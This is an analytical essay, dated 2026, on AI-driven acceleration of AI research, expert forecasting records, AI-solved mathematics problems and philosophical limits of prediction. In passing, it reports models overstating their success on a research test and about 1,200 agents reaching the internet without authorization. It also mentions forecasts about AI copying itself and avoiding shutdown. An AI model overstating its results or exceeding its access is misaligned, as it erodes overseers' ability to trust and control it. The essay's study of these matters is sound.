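| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 7 |

The 22-author paper cites historical estimates of the returns to research in three areas of AI, with central values of about 1.2 to 1.9. By its calculations, if AI did all the research and returns stayed in that range, progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks.

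In the simple model above, reaching that speed in a year and a half requires the first doubling to take about two months if r is 1.2, or a little under six months if r is 1.9. The conclusion therefore depends on the initial speed as well as on r.

The historical estimates may also be too high for this purpose. Over the years they cover, researchers had rapidly growing computing power for their experiments. If some of the progress came from that growth, adding researchers alone would achieve less than the estimates suggest. Returns that held for the past ten doublings could also fall during the next ten.

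### Experiments, ideas and the work that remains

Field's participants mentioned computing power more often than any other obstacle, in 11 of the 25 interviews. Researchers test ideas about AI by training models, and thinking can't replace those experiments. If a company with a thousand human researchers added a million AI researchers but no chips, each researcher would have about a thousandth as much computing power for experiments as before, and even less after setting aside the chips needed to run the AI researchers.

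People who expect an explosion reply that better researchers need fewer experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this in *TasteVal* (2026) by asking AI models and 24 experts to choose experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so differences in programming skill could not affect the result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, and the efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

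This is strong evidence against the common expectation that AI will find having good research ideas harder than carrying them out. Fifteen of Field's participants distinguished the two, and many held this view. But a factor of 2.3 is equivalent to only 2.3 times the computing power, a small part of what a workforce a thousand times larger would need. The three-month doubling would have to continue for about two more years to close that gap, and even a perfect researcher has to run some experiments.

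Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported a less impressive result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their success in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method.

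The two tests are compatible because choosing the next experiment on a set task takes judgment, while inventing a new method also takes an idea that no one has suggested. Epoch's test covered only one invention, and the models might have done better on another. The overstated reports may matter more than the scores, because AI systems that do research without people have to recognize their own failures. Two of Field's participants similarly said that AI can generate many ideas fairly easily, but that telling the good ones from the bad is harder.

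Even Anthropic's rise from 1% to 26% implies less acceleration than it seems to. If the 26% took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would go

1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

times as fast. Automating 90% would make it ten times as fast, and automating 99% a hundred times, so most of the acceleration would come from the last few tasks. This arithmetic leaves out the help that AI gives people with the other 74% of the work, and the extra research that a company can do when some of it becomes cheap. It also takes the company's own figure at face value. But it explains how automation could spread quickly for a while without much visible effect, and then have a very large one.

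### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to measure whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

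To measure progress, METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of AI ability. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) omits this limit and describes Anthropic as developing its systems twice as quickly as a year ago. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,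 explaining that it could help other AI developers.

A doubling is far short of the tenfold acceleration in ESPAI's version of the explosion argument. But that argument depends on whether one doubling leads to another, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), interprets METR's assessment in much the same way, but adds that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear.

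Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but later came to doubt the alarmed reading of them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as an explanation, but not faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. According to a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, if computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone could have made progress about 1.24 times as fast. The doubled rate is only an example, but Tadepalli thinks it extremely likely that computing power for experiments has grown faster than its earlier trend, since a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it.

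His argument weakens METR's 80% figure, but AI could still have contributed indirectly to the acceleration if Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive. The difference matters for the future because a company can't keep increasing its spending on chips as easily as it can copy software.

Tadepalli also questions what staff say about their own productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic employees reported that AI made them up to twelve times as fast. He calculates that even if the true figure were seven, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models, and he doubts that its researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its staff a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its people to avoid going back to an older model. Tadepalli calculates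 that this corresponds to working only about 1.3 times as fast, though he expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

METR has found similar reasons for caution. In a survey METR (2026) published in May 2026, respondents reported that, at the median, AI made them work three times as fast but increased the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that people in earlier studies had overestimated such gains. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey was weak evidence about risk.

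Measuring output instead of opinion doesn't resolve the disagreement. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) infers from this that AI coding tools have at least doubled what a researcher gets done, if each line of code is as good and concise as before. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

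Tadepalli also cites the recovery of Google DeepMind, which many observers, himself included, had dismissed as a contender. If better internal AI lets a company pull steadily further ahead, it is hard to explain how DeepMind caught up with weaker AI. He concedes that only the gap between released models has visibly closed. His argument is also more about who benefits from automated research than about how fast the whole field moves, since several companies could speed up together.

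The evidence from 2026 therefore supports the beginning of the 22 authors' argument better than the end. AI is doing a growing share of AI research, and progress at one company has probably accelerated, partly because of AI. *When AI Builds AI*, which came out of a July 2025 workshop of experts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two ways to interpret such facts. Some observers see the start of Good's intelligence explosion, while others see another useful tool, like the spreadsheet that replaced paper. Either side might expect a twofold acceleration at this stage.

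### Would a great AI researcher be good at everything else?

Even if the loop does run and AI becomes far better than people at AI research, it might not be able to run a hospital or negotiate a treaty. But the 22 authors expect that an explosion might rapidly produce superintelligent systems that transform many sectors of society, and one of Field's company researchers thought that recursive improvement would raise "all capabilities across the board".

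Tadepalli considers this the most important dispute about superintelligence, and thinks METR's findings provide no evidence on it. AI research suits automation because computers can run the experiments and score the results. In many other fields, success is harder to define, and the data needed to learn it may not exist. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, used METR's findings to estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually every mental task by the end of 2027. Someone who expects AI to stall in fields where it can't check its own work has no reason to change their mind because progress speeds up in fields where it can.

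The best reply is that learning from scarce data is itself a problem in AI research. People become competent doctors or diplomats after seeing far fewer examples than an AI system needs, so better learning methods must be possible. A machine that outdoes all human AI researchers is well placed to find them. This may well be right in the long run, but it leaves open how long the search would take. Some knowledge also has to come from slow observation. One PhD student told Field and colleagues that showing a new drug works can take months or years in the laboratory.

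People who worry about recursive self-improvement don't necessarily picture the same result. Conitzer joined a working group at an October 2026 event on AI safety, where participants tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead. Their suggestions ranged from repairing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that they had different scenarios in mind, which he sorts into three levels:

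- AI becomes a much stronger version of what exists now, but stays mainly in the digital world.
- AI also acts directly in the physical world, for example by running and building factories, while still reasoning in terms that people can understand.
- AI thinks in ways that people cannot follow at all.

Conitzer knows of no good argument for expecting one level over the others and is unsure whether anyone has thought hard about it. If he is right, even people who agree that self-improving AI is the world's most urgent problem may disagree about what it would do.

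### The case for AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the most developed argument against a sudden transition. The UCL survey team borrowed the phrase "normal technology" from them. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so they accept the weak reading of the transition claim, and they compare the coming change in people's jobs with that of the Industrial Revolution. But they expect the change to take decades, and they reject the idea that AI will inevitably escape human control.

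They separate four stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, developers turn it into products, people and organizations start to use the products, and finally organizations and laws change to make good use of them. Fast progress at the first stage is weak evidence of fast progress at the last. When electric motors became available, many factory owners replaced their steam engine with one and gained very little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings around many small motors and retrained their workers.

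Caution slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in practice it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Hospitals discover such failures only by trying a product on real patients, and they have to proceed more slowly when it could do more harm. Better products designed by AI would still need the same trials.

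Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic support this view. In a post on recursive self-improvement, they wrote that achieving it would not immediately change how industry produces things or how societies organize themselves because, as Conitzer quotes them, more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". Clark, who is also one of the 22 authors, evidently believes both that an explosion in AI research could happen and that most people would feel its effects at the slower pace of institutions.

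The strongest objection to the normal-technology thesis is that advanced AI, unlike any earlier technology, could help with its own adoption. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, but an advanced AI system might redesign a factory in an afternoon, explain the plan to the staff and write the software to run it. New firms built around AI would not have to wait for old ones to reorganize, and companies or armies that fear falling behind may abandon caution. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that planning was never the only obstacle, since managers still have to trust the system, regulators have to approve it, and firms have to find out in practice whether the plan works.

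Slow adoption also delays AI's benefits more than it protects people from its harms. A drug helps no one until hospitals use it, but an AI system could do great damage even if it had no customers. The 22 authors cite an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents reached the internet from inside the company without authorization. The authors also worry that an explosion could turn one company's or country's small lead into a decisive one before most of the economy had changed. Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy is familiar security work, including limits on what AI systems may access and the use of AI to help defenders. This is more convincing for today's AI than for systems far more capable than the defenders, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such systems are coming.

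### Large disagreements and small ones

Ege Erdil, whose review with Tamay Besiroglu found strong arguments for and against explosive growth, has put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, has put it at more than 50%. They disagree about whether an explosion by then is more likely than not, but both estimates imply that it is a serious possibility, neither certain nor absurd.

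The gap between them is also smaller than it sounds. Evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it is not would raise Erdil's estimate from 20% to 50%, because it would move the odds from 1:4 to 1:1. A few more years of data on AI research could easily provide such evidence.

The Forecasting Research Institute studied a much wider disagreement in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). In 2023 it brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, to discuss it for several weeks. At the end, the median concerned participant gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a similarly drastic collapse. The median skeptic gave it 0.12%. Neither group had moved far toward the other. The concerned group's median odds were about 200 times the skeptics', so reconciling the two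 groups would take far stronger evidence than reconciling Erdil and Kokotajlo.

The institute found little sign that the disagreement came from either side misunderstanding the other or failing to engage. The two groups also had broadly similar expectations for the years to 2030. Participants looked for questions whose answers by that date would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point.

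Both sides expected powerful AI by 2100. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would by then surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. They disagreed about how long it would take AI to go far beyond that, how often AI would develop goals that threaten people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected a difference in outlook. Skeptics gave more weight to how slowly the world has usually changed and wanted strong evidence for any exception, while concerned participants gave more weight to arguments about what a new kind of intelligence could do.

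The study had only 22 participants, so it cannot show how common either outlook is. Its questions were mainly about catastrophe, and people who agree about the size of a change can disagree about whether it will be a disaster. But the gap between the two groups almost closed when the institute extended the period from a century to a thousand years and counted other severe harms, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being. The median skeptic put the chance of these outcomes at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%.

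## How accurate have experts been about AI so far?

The skeptics and the concerned participants who spent weeks discussing AI risk in 2023 barely changed each other's minds. An outsider could compare them by checking whose earlier forecasts came true. The record for AI is short, but some forecasts made in 2022 or later can now be checked.

Researchers often score probability forecasts with a formula that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

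Brier score = (p − o)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and an answer of 50% always scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best score on average by giving the probability they really believe, so exaggeration doesn't pay.

### The tournament of 2022

Few forecasts about AI have been formally scored. Some of the best come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, 169 people forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts.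 By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes.

One question asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, which earns a Brier score of

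(0.086 − 1)² = 0.84.

Superforecasters had given it 2.3%, for a score of 0.95. Someone who knew nothing about AI and answered 50% would have scored far better than either group. But events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, so one bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, and researchers therefore average scores over many questions.

The other AI questions with outcomes went the same way. Three concerned benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI models:

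| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

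Experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four forecasts. Language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, which was enough to make all four forecasts wrong, so the misses are not independent pieces of evidence.

Although the specialists' forecasts were closer on AI, the two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions, and the specialists did worse on some climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 320,000 and specialists 600,000. The specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology,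 which put them closer on AI but further off on hydrogen and carbon removal. They may have known something about AI that the superforecasters missed, or they may simply have had the optimism of people who work on a technology, in a field where optimism happened to be right.

Neither group beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly, so their success doesn't show that extrapolating from past data is the best way to forecast AI. Expertise and practice still helped, since a sample of educated members of the public did much worse, with a typical score that would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about as much as moving from the middle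 of the field to the top sixth.

### A problem for 2050

In 2023, ESPAI, the survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, included a much harder mathematical task. An AI system would be given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, and would have to solve one "without more input from humans". Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast was an even chance of this being feasible by 2050, the latest date for any of the survey's 39 tasks.

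AI solved a Millennium Prize problem less than three years later. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and that a computer had checked it in Lean, a programming language for proofs.

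The circumstances closely match the survey's wording. A week earlier, OpenAI had set the system to work on all six Millennium problems that were still open, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The agents worked for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI.

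However, Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the system used an approach first developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been using a similar method on a related problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. He alleged that OpenAI took up the work after hearing of their progress, but OpenAI denied that the pair's work had influenced its own. Using a published method hardly disqualifies the result, since mathematicians build on earlier work and the survey's condition concerned help given after the system had started.

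The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is more famous but a looser match. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after dozens of people had compiled its 17 million lines and several independent programs had checked the logic. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four more checks, none of which found errors.

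Alpöge had hoped to attack this problem since he was a student, and he contributed substantially to the proof. By his account, he saw how two ideas might combine in a simplified case and guided the work to a setting where they could also be combined for the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". It supplied technical steps in areas where he has little mastery, and he published the proof before he fully understood the mathematics around it. The collaboration took about six weeks. Because Claude needed an expert's guidance for part of that time, the Riemann proof alone would not have met ESPAI's condition that the system work "without more input from humans".

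How bad was the forecast of 27 years? An even chance by 2050 leaves some chance of a much earlier date. If the chance had been the same every year, the probability of a solution within three years would have been

1 − 0.5^(3/27) = 0.07,

or 7%. The real forecast did not assume a constant chance, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the respondents need not have considered an early solution impossible. On the other hand, the survey counted a task as feasible once a leading company could achieve it in less than a year if it tried. By that definition the task was probably feasible by late 2025, about two years after the survey.

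### Better informed, and still surprised

People who forecast later had seen much more progress. In 2025, experts from several fields on the LEAP panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem. This condition is easier to meet than ESPAI's, and both 2026 proofs seem to meet it. The typical expert gave it about 10% by the end of 2027 and 20% by 2030. For 2040, Murphy and colleagues report a median of 60%, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and a quarter below 30%.

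This result favors the experts in the top quarter over those in the bottom quarter, but one result shouldn't change an outsider's trust in them very much. Suppose an outsider began by equally trusting two forecasters, one who gave an 81% chance of a solution before 2040 and one who gave 30%. A solution by then was 2.7 times as likely on the first forecaster's view, so the outsider's share of trust in that forecaster should rise from 50% to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.30), or 73%.

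LEAP may not count the question as settled yet. It relies on a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute that someone has found a solution, and a panel of five mathematicians must agree that AI's part was original, important and probably indispensable. The institute had not accepted the proof when TekCrispy's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved a Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) appeared, the day after OpenAI's announcement. A forecast can therefore turn out wrong some time before LEAP scores it as wrong.

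The forecasting site Metaculus did no better. The median forecast on its question *When will AI solve a Millennium problem* (2024) was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered, and the question also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal. On another Metaculus question, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), 230 forecasters put the chance at 38% before the proofs.

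Forecasts of when the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved were wrong until the last week. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Metaculus users expected a resolution around 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. He adds that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. Claude didn't foresee its own success either, and put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05% when someone asked.

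Specialists had examined the problem that summer. In August, an unreleased version of Claude improved a known result on a related question about the Riemann zeta function. Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* judged that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic did not expect the techniques behind the August result to lead to a proof. Neither statement was necessarily wrong, since Alpöge's timeline for the proof begins in October, with a different idea. But someone reading them in August would hardly have guessed that the proof was three months away.

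Forecasters can also overreact to a surprise. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, prediction market odds of someone settling P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the jump an overreaction.

### What ESPAI's respondents put in the wrong order

The remaining tasks that ESPAI's respondents thought were far off have done less to embarrass them:

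| Task | Even chance, counted from 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 27 years | Done |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose the theorems too | 22 years | Partly done |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper fit for a leading conference | 19 years | Disputable |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 years | Not demonstrated |
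| Replicate a published machine-learning study | 12 years | Disputable |

AI has proved theorems that any journal would want, but people chose the two problems, Navier-Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, and two results do not show that AI can do this routinely. The research tasks are harder to judge. In the experiments on AI research described earlier, a coding agent could run other people's machine-learning experiments, which is much of the work of replicating a study. Two models failed to match a recent human invention, but most conference papers do not contain an invention of that quality either. No one has publicly shown a robot that can wire a whole house from a one-sentence instruction.

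Respondents were more accurate about tasks that already seemed within reach. They gave AI at least a 50% chance each of being able to build a website that takes payments and to download and adapt a language model without help by 2028. AI coding agents can now do both, so those forecasts were at most a little too late.

Respondents were most wrong about the order in which AI would reach milestones. They expected a robot to wire a house about ten years before AI solved one of the great problems of mathematics, but AI solved such a problem first. They may have ranked the tasks by how hard they are for people. An electrician's training takes a few years, whereas generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But a computer can check a proof and let a system try again thousands of times, which isn't possible when wiring a real house. The surveys' predictions about the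 order of coming changes are likely to contain more mistakes of this kind.

### Three hours of work

Forecasts over a few months leave less room for error. METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model can complete at a given success rate, counted in hours of work for a human expert. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, LEAP asked what the longest time horizon at 80% success would be by the end of the year. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

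On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast for December and only about 20 minutes below the experts' forecast. The experts would have been right only if the record had barely risen over the remaining seven months.

The panel's longer forecast looks cautious for the same reason. The median expert gave an even chance that a model would reach eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Eight hours is only 1.4 doublings above the Mythos result, and the record had just doubled in a single step. The superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts in 2022 but now expected faster progress, perhaps because they had learned from their earlier mistakes.

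### Why early surprises are the first to show

Most of these errors are in the same direction, partly because of when people check the forecasts. In 2026, a forecast that something will happen around 2050 can be shown to be too slow if the event has already happened, but nobody can yet show that it was too fast. A count of errors among recent long-range forecasts would therefore lean toward "too slow" even if the forecasters had no bias.

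The tournament's AI questions don't have this problem, because they had fixed dates that have passed, and they also suggest that forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. Some older forecasts expected progress too soon. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do within twenty years. This is close to what ESPAI calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which had not arrived by 1985. In 1958, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997. The prediction about mathematics was also decades too early, although later expert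 forecasts about machines that do mathematics were decades too late.

A more recent example is from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said at a conference that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was obvious that AI would do better within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals use AI to help read scans but still employ and train radiologists. Hinton was at least right that software would get better at recognizing patterns in images. But his advice also depended on reading images being nearly the whole job, and radiologists also carry out procedures, decide which scans a patient needs and discuss the results with other doctors.

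Scoring every forecast on an old list is a better test than looking at famous mistakes, which people remember because they were mistakes. In 1967, the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the year 2000. Richard Albright had a panel judge them for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). Fewer than half had come true by 2000, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had, perhaps because the steady fall in the cost of computing made those fields easier to foresee. This is mildly encouraging for forecasts of AI, if AI progress depends on similar trends.

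Forecasts of human-level AI have a worse reputation. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third of the predicted dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when it was made, and the experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. Dates that keep receding in this way have little basis. The ESPAI figures have moved less regularly. In 2016, respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of existing by 2025. The 2022 survey moved the date for a 10% chance back to 2029, and the 2023 survey brought it forward to 2027. HLMI did not exist by 2025, which is consistent with the 2016 forecast but is a weak test of it, since respondents had already thought that outcome the most likely.

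### Abilities and their consequences

AI has mostly gained new abilities sooner than recent forecasts predicted, which gives some reason to expect that experts' dates for similar abilities are also too late. But the transition claim is about AI's effects on the world, which the forecasting questions scored so far barely cover. Winning a gold medal at the Olympiad, for example, did little to change how people work. Someone could have predicted every benchmark result correctly without knowing whether AI will matter as much as electricity.

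Eliezer Yudkowsky sees a stronger connection. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test of success, including making better AI. If he is right, the mathematical surprises are early evidence for an intelligence explosion, and the people who failed to foresee them have probably underestimated that possibility too. But his argument covers only abilities that a computer can test quickly, and Hinton's prediction about radiologists shows that working life can change much more slowly than software.

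The tournament tested whether accuracy on short-term questions could identify the people to trust on long-term ones, and found that it could not. The correlations between participants' scores on the first 38 questions and their estimates of the long-run risks to humanity were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others. Sarma and colleagues found a shortage of scored forecasts about AGI, and there are almost none about the scale of social change. No group of experts has a track record on that subject, and LEAP's question about AI's impact can never provide one.

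The next set of tournament questions, due in 2030, comes somewhat closer to testing whether AI is bringing a large transition. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and specialists gave 9%. Other questions concern the share of people in developed countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of US output that comes from software and information services. These measure changes in the economy rather than what AI systems can do, although a fall in the number of people working could have causes other than AI.

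## Can anyone forecast a change that present concepts do not cover?

Forecasters have so far answered questions about things that someone could describe in advance, such as a gold medal, the price of hydrogen or the share of people in work. On the strongest reading of the transition claim, people cannot picture the transition's results with their present concepts, so nobody could write a forecasting question about them.

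Researchers who expect an unimaginable change can agree on its size, its date or their own ignorance, but not on what it will consist of. They are like two people in front of a sealed crate, who can agree that they have no idea what is inside or, after trying to lift it, both guess that it weighs over a ton. If both think it holds a printing press, they agree about its content, but then the content is not unimaginable.

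The philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre, and Vinge in his essay on the singularity, give different reasons why some of the future cannot be predicted. If they are right, nobody can foresee the content of certain changes, but people may still be able to foresee whether a change will happen, how fast it will be and how large it will be.

### Popper on future knowledge

Popper was arguing against theories, Marxism above all, whose followers believed they had found the laws by which history unfolds. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, he claimed to have shown that predicting the course of history is impossible "for strictly logical reasons". His argument has three steps:

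1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mainly on its second step. To predict today what physicists will discover in 2050, a forecaster would have to state the discovery, and physicists would then know it today.

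This argument applies to the content of a discovery but not to whether someone will make one. In 2020, even a person with no idea how to settle the Riemann hypothesis could have predicted that mathematicians would eventually do it. The dates forecasters gave were years too late, since the proof came in November 2026, but a forecaster could have given the right date without knowing the proof. So the second step is true of what people will know, but unproven for how much they will know or how soon.

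Popper wrote that his argument rules out only predictions of developments that new knowledge may influence, not every kind of social prediction. That still includes most predictions about AI, since almost everything about its future depends on what researchers find out.

How much this undermines forecasting depends on what counts as a prediction. Lohse (2025), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, rejects other arguments that social events are unpredictable in principle, including one from chaos theory. He points out that when social scientists predict something, they mean that they can say roughly how a society will develop, with a certain probability. Nobody expects them to say what an organization will do on a particular day.

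Lohse's main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's computer model. Simulated residents of two types prefer not to have too many neighbors of the other type, for example no more than 70%. Even this mild preference reliably leads to segregated neighborhoods. No formula gives the final map in advance, but a computer can run through all the moves faster than real people would make them, and Lohse counts the result as a genuine prediction.

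The example also shows the limit of such predictions. The simulation works because the modeler knows the rules residents follow when deciding to move. Nobody knows what rules a society would follow if machines far more intelligent than people made many of its decisions.

### MacIntyre and the wheel

MacIntyre makes the point about knowledge more precise with an example he credits to Popper. Somebody in the Old Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the forecaster struggles to describe a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle. He then stops, because by describing the wheel he has already invented it, so nobody can invent it later.

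To predict an invention, a person has to say what it is. When the invention consists of a radically new concept, saying what it is amounts to inventing it. So nobody can predict such an invention. MacIntyre thinks the same is true outside technology, and gives as examples the beginnings of tragedy in ancient Athens and Luther's doctrine that faith alone saves.

MacIntyre's argument depends heavily on the word "radically". Jules Verne wrote about flying machines before anyone built a practical one, but MacIntyre doesn't count this against his argument, because anyone who knew about birds and machines could combine the two ideas. He also excludes lucky prophecies, since he is asking what people can predict on rational grounds. H. G. Wells wrote about "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel, long before physicists discovered nuclear fission. He had the name and some idea of the destruction, but his bombs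 kept exploding for days, unlike real atomic bombs.

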